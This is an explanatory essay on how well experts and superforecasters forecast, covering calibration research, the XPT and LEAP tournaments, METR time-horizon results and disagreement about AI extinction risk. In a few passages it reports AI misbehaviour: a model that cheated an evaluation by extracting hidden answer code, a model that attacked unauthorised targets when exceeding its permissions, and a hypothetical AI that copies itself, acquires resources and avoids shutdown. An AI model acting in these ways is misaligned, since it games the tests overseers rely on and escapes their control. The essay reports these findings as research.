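| Weather forecasters | Chance of rain | When they say 70%, it rains about 70% of the time |
| Physicians | Patients' chances of survival | Reasonably well calibrated |
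| Physicists | Physical constants | 10–40% of new results were surprises, compared with an expected 2% |
| Energy forecasters | US energy demand in 1990 | Almost half of the errors were larger than a margin that should have covered 95% |
| Financial analysts | Growth in company earnings | Much too optimistic |
| Political experts | World events | Generally overconfident |

The figure for physicists comes from a 1986 study by Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff, summarised in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999). When physicists measure a constant such as the speed of light, they also report the uncertainty of the result as a standard deviation. Henrion and Fischhoff counted a later measurement as a surprise if it differed from the earlier one by more than 2.3 of these standard deviations. If physicists had judged their uncertainty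 correctly, about 2% of later measurements would have been surprises.

Physicists can be very accurate and still be overconfident. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 kilometres per second too low. The error was only about 0.006%, but the agreement between laboratories made the wrong value look secure. Scientists who know their colleagues' results may look for mistakes until their own result agrees, then stop.

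The energy forecasts show that learning more about a subject need not improve calibration. In 1983, 1985 and 1987, the US Department of Energy published forecasts for 1990, each with an upper and a lower value. The later forecasts were generally closer to the truth, but their ranges were narrower, so the errors were just as large relative to the stated uncertainty. The department did not say how much confidence it had in its ranges. The figure in the table comes from a curve fitted to the errors and assumes that the ranges were meant to contain the true value 68% of the time.

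The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts for many years and published a book on them in 2005. The experts were often wrong both when they felt sure an event would happen and when they had ruled one out.

Experts who are well calibrated on one task are not always well calibrated on another. Physicians can estimate a patient's chance of survival quite well, but a 1982 review of medical writing on breast cancer found that they confused the chance that a woman with cancer has a positive X-ray with the chance that a woman with a positive X-ray has cancer. The second can be far lower, because most women who have the X-ray do not have cancer.

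### When experts can learn

In 1994 Fergus Bolger and George Wright reviewed studies of expert judgement and found good performance in six and poor performance in nine. They argued that experts do well only when the task is learnable and resembles their normal work, including the form in which they give their answers. A task is learnable if experts have relevant data and find out soon enough whether they were right.

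Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion in 2009, although Kahneman had mostly studied the failures of intuition and Klein its successes. They agreed that experts can trust their intuition only if the environment is regular enough for the same signs to keep leading to the same results, and if they have had enough practice to learn those signs. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

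Weather forecasters are the best example of well-calibrated experts. They have a great deal of data, forecast similar events again and again, and know by the next day whether it rained. Their forecasts also cannot change the weather. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn described a busy waiter whose predictions can affect the outcome. The waiter guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them worse service. When they tip badly, the waiter concludes that the guess was right.

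People also have to pay attention to the feedback. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but a 1986 study found that they judged the frequency of different hands no better than other people did, perhaps because they had no reason to keep track.

Vague forecasts can also prevent learning, because people can't learn much from an outcome when it is unclear what probability was forecast. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

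The answer format also matters. In a 1988 experiment on short-term forecasts, such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar within two months, 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. This slightly favours percentages, which most AI surveys use, over the 1-in-X format that made the college graduates' estimates much lower. But the students were not judging very small risks, for which odds may work better.

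### Benchmarks, incidents and extinction

Psychologists worked out these conditions in other fields, but it is possible to ask how well different kinds of AI forecast meet them.

Short-range forecasts of benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, meet the conditions for learning good judgement fairly well. Developers publish scores for each new model, so forecasters have past data and find out within months how wrong they were. The patterns are less regular than they could be, because a new training method can break a trend. If practice makes anyone good at forecasting AI, it should do so on these questions, and forecasters' accuracy scores can show whether it has.

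AI incidents, such as a system deceiving its users or helping someone break into a network, are harder to forecast. They happen often enough to provide some data, but the count depends on what companies report and what qualifies as an incident. Thomson and colleagues argue that experts can learn about rare accidents from detailed investigations, even without frequent feedback. When a Turkish army helicopter crashed, a committee published the causes and every unit received the report. Similar investigations could work for AI, although a developer may replace a model within months, and the causes of old incidents may not apply to the new one. This is less of a problem for helicopters, because a hydraulic system is about as likely to fail this year as last year.

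Forecasting an AI incident can lead people to prevent it, which makes the forecast hard to assess. If a developer expects people to misuse a model and adds safeguards, the absence of misuse doesn't show whether the forecast was wrong or the safeguards worked.

Extinction offers no past cases or feedback to learn from. Wright and colleagues expect experts on one-off events like this to judge about as badly as the public, with the same biases. That may be too harsh on AI specialists, who know useful things that most people don't, such as how well a particular safety method works. They can test and improve this knowledge, but they cannot practise turning it into a probability of extinction. Neither can superforecasters, whose feedback came from questions on other subjects.

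Experts' mistakes about unfamiliar dangers can also make people feel too safe. In the early 1990s British politicians selectively quoted experts to reassure the public that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" was unlikely to infect people. People did catch the disease and die, and the experts had predicted the number of deaths poorly.

When nobody can check the forecasts, Wright and colleagues recommend at least making sure they are consistent. This would catch someone who gave extinction from loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI in general. It would not help to choose between 1% and 50%, because both can be consistent. Splitting a question into parts and multiplying the answers, as Carlsmith did, guarantees one kind of consistency. But in a 1988 study, combined probabilities calculated from people's separate answers were no better calibrated than the ones people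 gave directly.

### Training, selection and averaging

The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting competition sponsored by the American intelligence agencies, tested whether training makes people's forecasts more accurate. Between 2011 and 2015 it ran four yearly tournaments with 100 to 150 questions each, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. It randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not. The training took less than an hour and taught people to look for comparable cases and base rates, average separate estimates, adjust their forecasts by the right amount when news arrived, and watch for common biases.

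Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones every year:

| Tournament | Improvement from training in probability |
|---|---|
| First | 10% |
| Second | 12% |
| Third | 6% |
| Fourth | 7% |

A 10% improvement would lower a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18. That is modest, but impressive for an hour of training, especially since a simple warning about publicity and vivid memories did not help students judge causes of death in a 1978 study. The training may have worked better than the warning because it taught forecasters what to do instead. The analysis covered only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a year, so the training might be less helpful to people with little interest in forecasting.

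In the fourth year, trained forecasters recorded which principles they had used. Those who mentioned comparable cases tended to be more accurate, while a lesson on political science did not seem to help. Forecasters chose when to use each principle, so looking for comparable cases may not have caused the greater accuracy. If it did, the training would help least with questions like AI extinction, where people cannot agree on which cases are comparable.

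Each year the project also put its best performers, the original superforecasters, together in elite teams. With thousands of people forecasting, some will do well by luck. If 1,000 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one of them would get all ten right, and that person would do no better than anyone else the next year. The superforecasters, however, stayed highly accurate for two years across hundreds of questions, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. Ability, practice, motivation and the company of other good forecasters all seem to have contributed, so the project probably improved these people's forecasting as well as identifying their skill.

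Averaging forecasts helps because the average forecast can never get a worse Brier score than the forecasters get on average, though the best forecaster may still beat it. Suppose one person gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 90%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01 (lower is better), which average 0.085, while their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. If the event does not happen, their scores average 0.585 and the 75% forecast scores 0.5625.

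Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares, such as the physicists' error about the speed of light, but discussion can sometimes do better. Gene Rowe and George Wright found in 1999 that when experts revised their answers over several rounds of the Delphi method, the more accurate ones changed their answers less, so the group's opinion should move towards theirs. In the XPT, however, neither the experts nor the superforecasters moved much, so how little they moved does not indicate which group was right.

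All of these gains come from questions that researchers could score, and the project's tournaments each lasted less than a year. Nobody has shown that an hour of training, or a place on an elite team, improves forecasts for 2100. Training might still prevent some simple mistakes, such as the conjunction fallacy.

### Whether regulators can rely on experts

Regulators have to decide how far to trust experts when the public disagrees with them. Cass Sunstein's view that experts are less prone to bias than the public supports deferring to experts. This view is most convincing where experts have good data and feedback, as weather forecasters do.

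David Dana thinks regulators should not treat experts as exempt from cognitive biases. As Johnson reports, Dana argues that these biases are part of how the human brain works, so training can reduce them only a little. For some biases, including the tendency to care too much about immediate losses and too little about later ones, he found no study in which experts did better than lay people. Committees may not solve the problem either, because research has found no clear difference between the biases of groups and those of individuals.

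Experts' opinions also vary with who they are and where they work. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, found differences between toxicologists in industry, universities and government. The toxicologists also disagreed sharply about whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people, so a regulator who wants to follow expert opinion on that question has to choose between conflicting views.

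Johnson supports Dana's side with examples from the history of nuclear physics. Robert Oppenheimer gave theoretical reasons why uranium atoms could not split, and changed his mind only when a colleague showed him the signals from an experiment. George Kistiakowsky, who watched the first atomic bomb test from a mound five miles away, expected an explosion equal to about 1,000 tons of TNT, but it was equal to 18,600 tons. Johnson picked these mistakes to make a point, so they cannot show how often physicists misjudge danger.

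His stronger argument is about experts' self-interest, and it would hold even if they had no biases. American regulators often act when a private company's product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. Yet the government laboratory that ran the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started it up although one model in its safety report put the risk of creating dangerous strange matter at up to 1 in 10,000, later changed to 1 in 100,000. The laboratory's scientists would have died with everyone else in a disaster, but they stood to gain far more from the experiment.

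Johnson therefore thinks agencies can regulate other people well, but should not be the only judges of their own experiments. He wants courts to check such decisions for signs of haste or self-interest, which a judge can do without understanding the physics. A court took a narrower view of its role in 1997, when campaigners tried to stop NASA from launching *Cassini*, a space probe that carried plutonium. The judge ruled that the court could check whether NASA had considered the risks, but could not second-guess its expertise. An AI company that assesses the safety of its own model is in much the same position as the laboratory, so a regulator has reason to want a second opinion even if the company's experts are the best in the field.

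## How AI forecasts have scored

Forecasts of near-term AI capabilities are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, because developers publish new results every few months. The XPT and LEAP both recorded capability forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public, and some of the outcomes are now known.

### The first 38 questions from the XPT

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 XPT, 38 had resolved by September 2025. These covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field.

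The institute compared people's accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the median is more accurate than about 84% of people. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Participants had spent months on these subjects, so effort may explain some of the gap, along with knowledge and skill.

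As individuals, the experts and superforecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. That may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

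### Four AI results

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result AI reached. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
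| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was a small error at most, but the olympiad forecasts were bad. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' 8.6% and the superforecasters' 2.3% get Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts were closer, but anyone relying on either group would have been very surprised by the result.

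The last column is roughly a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. The four results are far from independent, because they all came from the same general improvement in language models, so multiplying their ratios to get about 65 to 1 would overstate the evidence. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only two or three to one.

The experts and superforecasters scored level overall, so if the experts did better on AI, they must have done worse on other topics. They did worse on climate technology, for example. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

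In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Perhaps the AI experts understood their field better than the superforecasters did. But specialists may also tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, and AI happened to advance quickly.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

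In a more recent test, in April and May 2026, LEAP asked people to forecast a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert takes to do it. It then gives a model more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 80% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than a human would, so a three-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for three hours.

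The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these median forecasts:

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The question was about the longest horizon reached, so the public's median was already too low with more than seven months to go. A horizon 24 minutes longer would pass the other two medians.

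The record as it stood in December is harder to state exactly. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. He does not give the success rate. If it is 50%, the 80% horizon must be shorter.

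There are three rough ways to estimate the 80% horizon:

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Divide a 40-hour week by 8, about the ratio between the leading 50% and 80% horizons in early 2026 | 5 hours |
| Extend Mythos Preview's result to early December, doubling every 3.6 months | 12 hours |
| Convert a general index of AI capability into METR's measure, for 1 September | 26.7 hours |

The author and investor Ramez Naam calculated the last figure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) to argue that such numbers exaggerate what AI can do at work. The estimates differ fivefold, but all are well above 3.5 hours. Experts and superforecasters almost certainly underestimated progress again, though nobody can yet say by how much.

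The measure is becoming less reliable. METR warned in May that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task the model had extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that errors in the human completion times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time hardly changed in the same analysis, so the speed of progress is more certain than the length of the horizons.

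The forecasts may have been too low because their medians fit an older, slower trend, whether or not forecasters thought in those terms. To get from 1.5 to 3.5 hours between 20 April and the end of the year, the horizon would have to double every 209 days. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a long-run doubling time of 210 days, but puts the 2025 figure at about 135 days. Doubling every 135 days would have given a horizon of 5.6 hours by the end of the year.

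People who work on these measurements have made the same mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed forecasts she had made in January, before the year's first big releases. She had expected the longest 50% horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By 5 March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she thought this forecast was much too conservative. If the final figure is about 40 hours, the error will be much less serious than her title suggests, because a well-calibrated forecaster should expect a result at or above the top of such a range one time in five.

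### Other LEAP forecasts

Most of LEAP's early questions were about 2030 or 2040, but AI has already exceeded some of the forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked what AI would score by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. The median forecast was 75% among experts and 50% among the public. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more.

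In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 97.6%. LEAP had asked about Tiers 1 to 3, so this does not formally resolve the question. But a model that solves nearly all the hardest problems is unlikely to fail a quarter of the easier ones, and the forecast has more than three years left to run.

The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. A 60% forecast therefore gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and score below 0.04, while another quarter gave less than 30% and score above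 0.49.

The Brier score does not reflect how early the proof came. A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is only a 4% chance in the first year, and most experts probably thought the proof was more likely to come in the later years.

These misses should not all count separately, for the same reason as in the XPT. LEAP's forecasts about AI use could also turn out differently. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030 and to use 7% of the country's electricity. Progress on mathematics problems does not show whether either forecast is right, because companies can be slow to adopt a technology that works.

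Forecasts of fast progress have also been wrong. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that AI might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to Murphy and colleagues, the leaders of the main AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, which most of the panel rejected. The panel has underestimated progress on several measures, but this does not show that the company leaders are right.

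### Whether faster progress means more danger

There is a simple argument that anyone who was surprised by AI's progress has also underestimated the danger. An AI system cannot take control from humans unless it is capable enough, so evidence that capable systems are coming sooner should raise the probability of a takeover.

Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe rests on six premises, one of which is that people will be able to build sufficiently capable AI by 2070. He gave that premise a 65% chance. If he became certain of it and kept his other probabilities the same, his estimate of catastrophe would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. In general, someone who gives such AI a probability p of arriving can multiply their risk estimate by at most 1/p in this way.

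That limit makes it hard to explain the gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters by expectations about AI progress alone. For a superforecaster's estimate to rise from 0.38% to 3%, they would have to start out giving only about a 13% chance that sufficiently capable AI will exist by 2100. Some may have been that doubtful in 2022. In 2026, however, LEAP's superforecasters and experts both gave a median probability of 80% that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. LEAP defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If someone who starts at 80% became certain that such AI would exist, their risk estimate would rise by only a quarter.

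The calculation leaves out timing, which may matter more. If researchers need 20 years to learn how to control very capable AI, a system that arrives in five years is far more dangerous than the same system arriving in 30. Earlier arrival would then raise both the probability that such a system exists and the probability that control fails.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a version of this argument in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He discusses a METR study that found Anthropic's models improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. He thinks AI may be less than a year from improving itself without human help, and that such a fast transition would probably kill everyone. The METR study supports his view of the speed much more strongly than his view of the outcome, which also depends on how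 hard it is to control such a system.

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on problems with checkable answers, but this may not mean they underestimate the risk of AI taking over the world, which is not that kind of problem. In METR's November update, models had to design evaluations for its researchers to use, and staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

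Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on their employees' real tasks is only minutes. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the same models, estimates converted to METR's scale were 33 and 41 times longer. If Naam is right, a superforecaster who underestimated scores on the MATH benchmark may still have judged AI's practical abilities quite well.

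This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of power, but a weaker reason to worry less about the risk. One of the newer models METR tested, Opus 5.5, was rated "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. A system that was exceptionally good at breaking into computers could also be dangerous even if it couldn't do an employee's job well.

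More capable systems may also behave better. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a very hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked unauthorised targets 48% of the time, and its more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time. The result shows that bad behaviour need not increase with every gain in capability, but one test by the company that sells both models cannot show that the underlying problem has gone away.

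LEAP's own panellists do not seem to equate progress with harm. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026 they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The table compares changes in the average rating with the share who expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years:

| Group | Rating in 2025 | Rating in 2026 | Expect a positive effect |
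|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | 69.8% |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | 57.5% |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | 42.0% |

The public expected the smallest impact and was the least optimistic about it. The last column does not measure extinction risk, because someone can expect AI to be good for the country and still think there is a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

On balance, people who underestimated AI's progress have some reason to raise their estimate of the danger, mainly because there may be less time to prepare. How much they should raise it depends on how hard they think AI is to control, which benchmark forecasts do not test.

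### Why scores cannot settle the risk of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the XPT's more accurate forecasters agreed about long-range risk. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' risk estimates for 2100. It also calculated the correlation between accuracy and each estimate. All the correlations were close to zero, so the scores give no reason to trust the worried participants more than the unworried ones, or the reverse.

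Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-range questions. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on people's scores and would hide a modest relationship. The questions also rewarded opposite habits. Someone who gives low probabilities to everything would do well on questions about unlikely disasters that did not happen, and badly on questions about AI benchmarks.

Testing the risk estimates directly would require many comparable cases. Suppose 100 independent civilisations each developed AI under much the same conditions as ours. The chance that none died out would be about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰) if the true risk were 3%, and about 68% (0.9962¹⁰⁰) if it were 0.38%.

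| Cases without an extinction | Chance if the risk is 3% | Chance if the risk is 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 74% | 96% |
| 100 | 5% | 68% |

There is only one human civilisation to observe, and its survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' lower estimate over the experts' by only 1.03 to 1. Even in an impossible experiment with a hundred such civilisations, all of which survived, the ratio would be about 14 to 1, which is strong but not conclusive evidence.

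Forecasting tournaments are therefore poorly suited to this subject. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) notes that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that short-range questions that can stand in for the long-range outcome are hard to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, to find out which kinds of forecaster predict progress best. Such tournaments would help to establish how fast AI is improving, a question on which experts and superforecasters now mostly agree.

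More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts' view of AI progress by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91. After a no, someone who had trusted both groups equally would trust the superforecasters 52% to 48%.

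## Why specialists and superforecasters still disagree

The XPT was a debate as well as a forecasting contest, so it offers a rough test of whether bias explains the gap on AI. If the AI experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% came from a mistake that a well-informed opponent could point out, four months of argument should have brought the two groups closer together.

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with one of the organisers, describes the design. Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers combined these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote more than five million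 words explaining their reasoning across the stages.

The organisers set aside money for accurate short-range forecasts, to be paid out in 2024 and 2030. They also gave cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. But they could not pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so the long-range questions needed a different reward.

### Rewards for predicting other people

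The organisers used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Each participant gave their own probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then predicted the superforecasters' answers and the experts' answers.

In 2022 Karger and colleagues explained why this might work. If forecasters cannot collude, and expect the other group to study the question carefully, their best strategy is to study it carefully too and report what they find. They also learn within days how well they did. Karger's team tested the idea on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions. The team gave a third no reward for accuracy, rewarded a third for being close to the truth, and rewarded a third for being close to superforecasters' answers. The two rewarded groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unrewarded group.

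Reciprocal scoring cannot correct an error that the whole target group shares. If superforecasters put a risk at 0.4%, someone with good reason to think it is 5% still scores better by predicting 0.4%.

The XPT also paid nothing for participants' own estimates for 2100, which are its headline figures, so they could hold extreme views of the distant future without risking money. The tournament therefore tested participants' arguments much better than their willingness to bet on their views.

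People who were good at predicting others gave lower estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute:

| Group | Median of everyone | Median of the best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

These scores are weak evidence for the low numbers. The best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts, and they are a small social group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Someone who assumes that everyone thinks alike will also score well if their own opinion is typical.

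### How far the forecasts moved

These are the median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 at the start and end of the tournament:

| | First forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Ratio | 12 | 8 |

The gap in percentage points more than halved, but only because the experts moved towards the superforecasters, who themselves moved slightly further away.

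Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash". The fall in the experts' median forecast is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent, which they were not, because the participants had spent months debating in teams. News about AI safety may have reassured the experts. About half of the experts dropped out, and if the most worried ones left, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger suspects that those who left would not have changed their forecasts much if they had stayed.

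The debate was uneven in quality. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one random philosopher's opinion. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, one participant said they had often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another wondered whether team loyalty had made both sides stubborn. A debate like this could easily leave a mistake uncorrected, so the lack of movement in forecasts does not rule out a correctable bias.

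### Whether rational people would have agreed

A famous argument holds that reasonable people should not disagree this much. Robert Aumann proved that rational people with identical priors (the probabilities they start with before seeing the evidence) cannot go on disagreeing once they all know one another's estimates and know that everyone is rational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains this result but adds that the assumption of identical priors is problematic.

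When people start from different priors, the same evidence can widen their disagreement. Suppose one person starts at 20% and another at 0.12%, and both learn something that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The first should move to 56% and the second to 0.6%. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 55, even though they agree about the evidence and neither has made a mistake.

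In their 2025 article on the XPT, Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement makes sense if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where there was little risk of an embarrassing result. They report that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

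The first finding is consistent with sound judgement, since anyone who expects danger only from systems far more capable than those of 2022 should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

The second finding shows a real error, because the organisers could compare the predictions with people's answers. But the error concerns other people's opinions and may have little bearing on anyone's judgement of AI. It is also easier to detect in worried people. Someone who puts the risk at 40% and assumes that the experts agree overestimates the experts' figure by 37 percentage points, while someone at 0.1% who assumes the same underestimates it by only about 3.

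Superforecasters could also have looked for confirming evidence. One who expected the world to carry on much as before would have found many reassuring examples, and had as little reason as a specialist to worry about being proved wrong in 2100.

### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. They called it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree.

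The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on the case for concern and questioned AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise that person's view.

The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI, and only one mentioned learning more about a point in the debate (how often other species had died out after humans arrived).

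The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A future in which billions of people lived permanently under the control of AI did not count, so the worried group's estimate would probably have been higher under the usual definition. Some members of the two groups were also much closer than the medians suggest. By the end, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2% and the least worried member of the other group put it at 2.4%.

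This was a better debate than the XPT's. Participants on each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is an unlikely cause of the gap. But the organisers had picked sceptics who put the risk below 1% after months of argument in the XPT, so they had already proved hard to persuade.

People do not change their minds easily in other subjects either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% described a change in beliefs, 24% described none and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

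### Questions that might change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They and the participants came up with about 250, most of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 and studied four in more depth. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and how worried they would be if it happened.

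Suppose someone puts the risk at 25%, and a fairly informative crux for them is an event they give a 20% chance. If the event happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it does not, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by probability, these average 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, or 25%. The average has to equal their current estimate, because anyone who expects to be less worried later, on balance, should be less worried now.

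One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. If it did not happen by 2030, the worried group would become slightly less worried. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average reduce the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

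Even after an AI system had shown it could do all of these things, the typical sceptic would have put the risk at 1%, still far lower than the typical member of the other group already put it.

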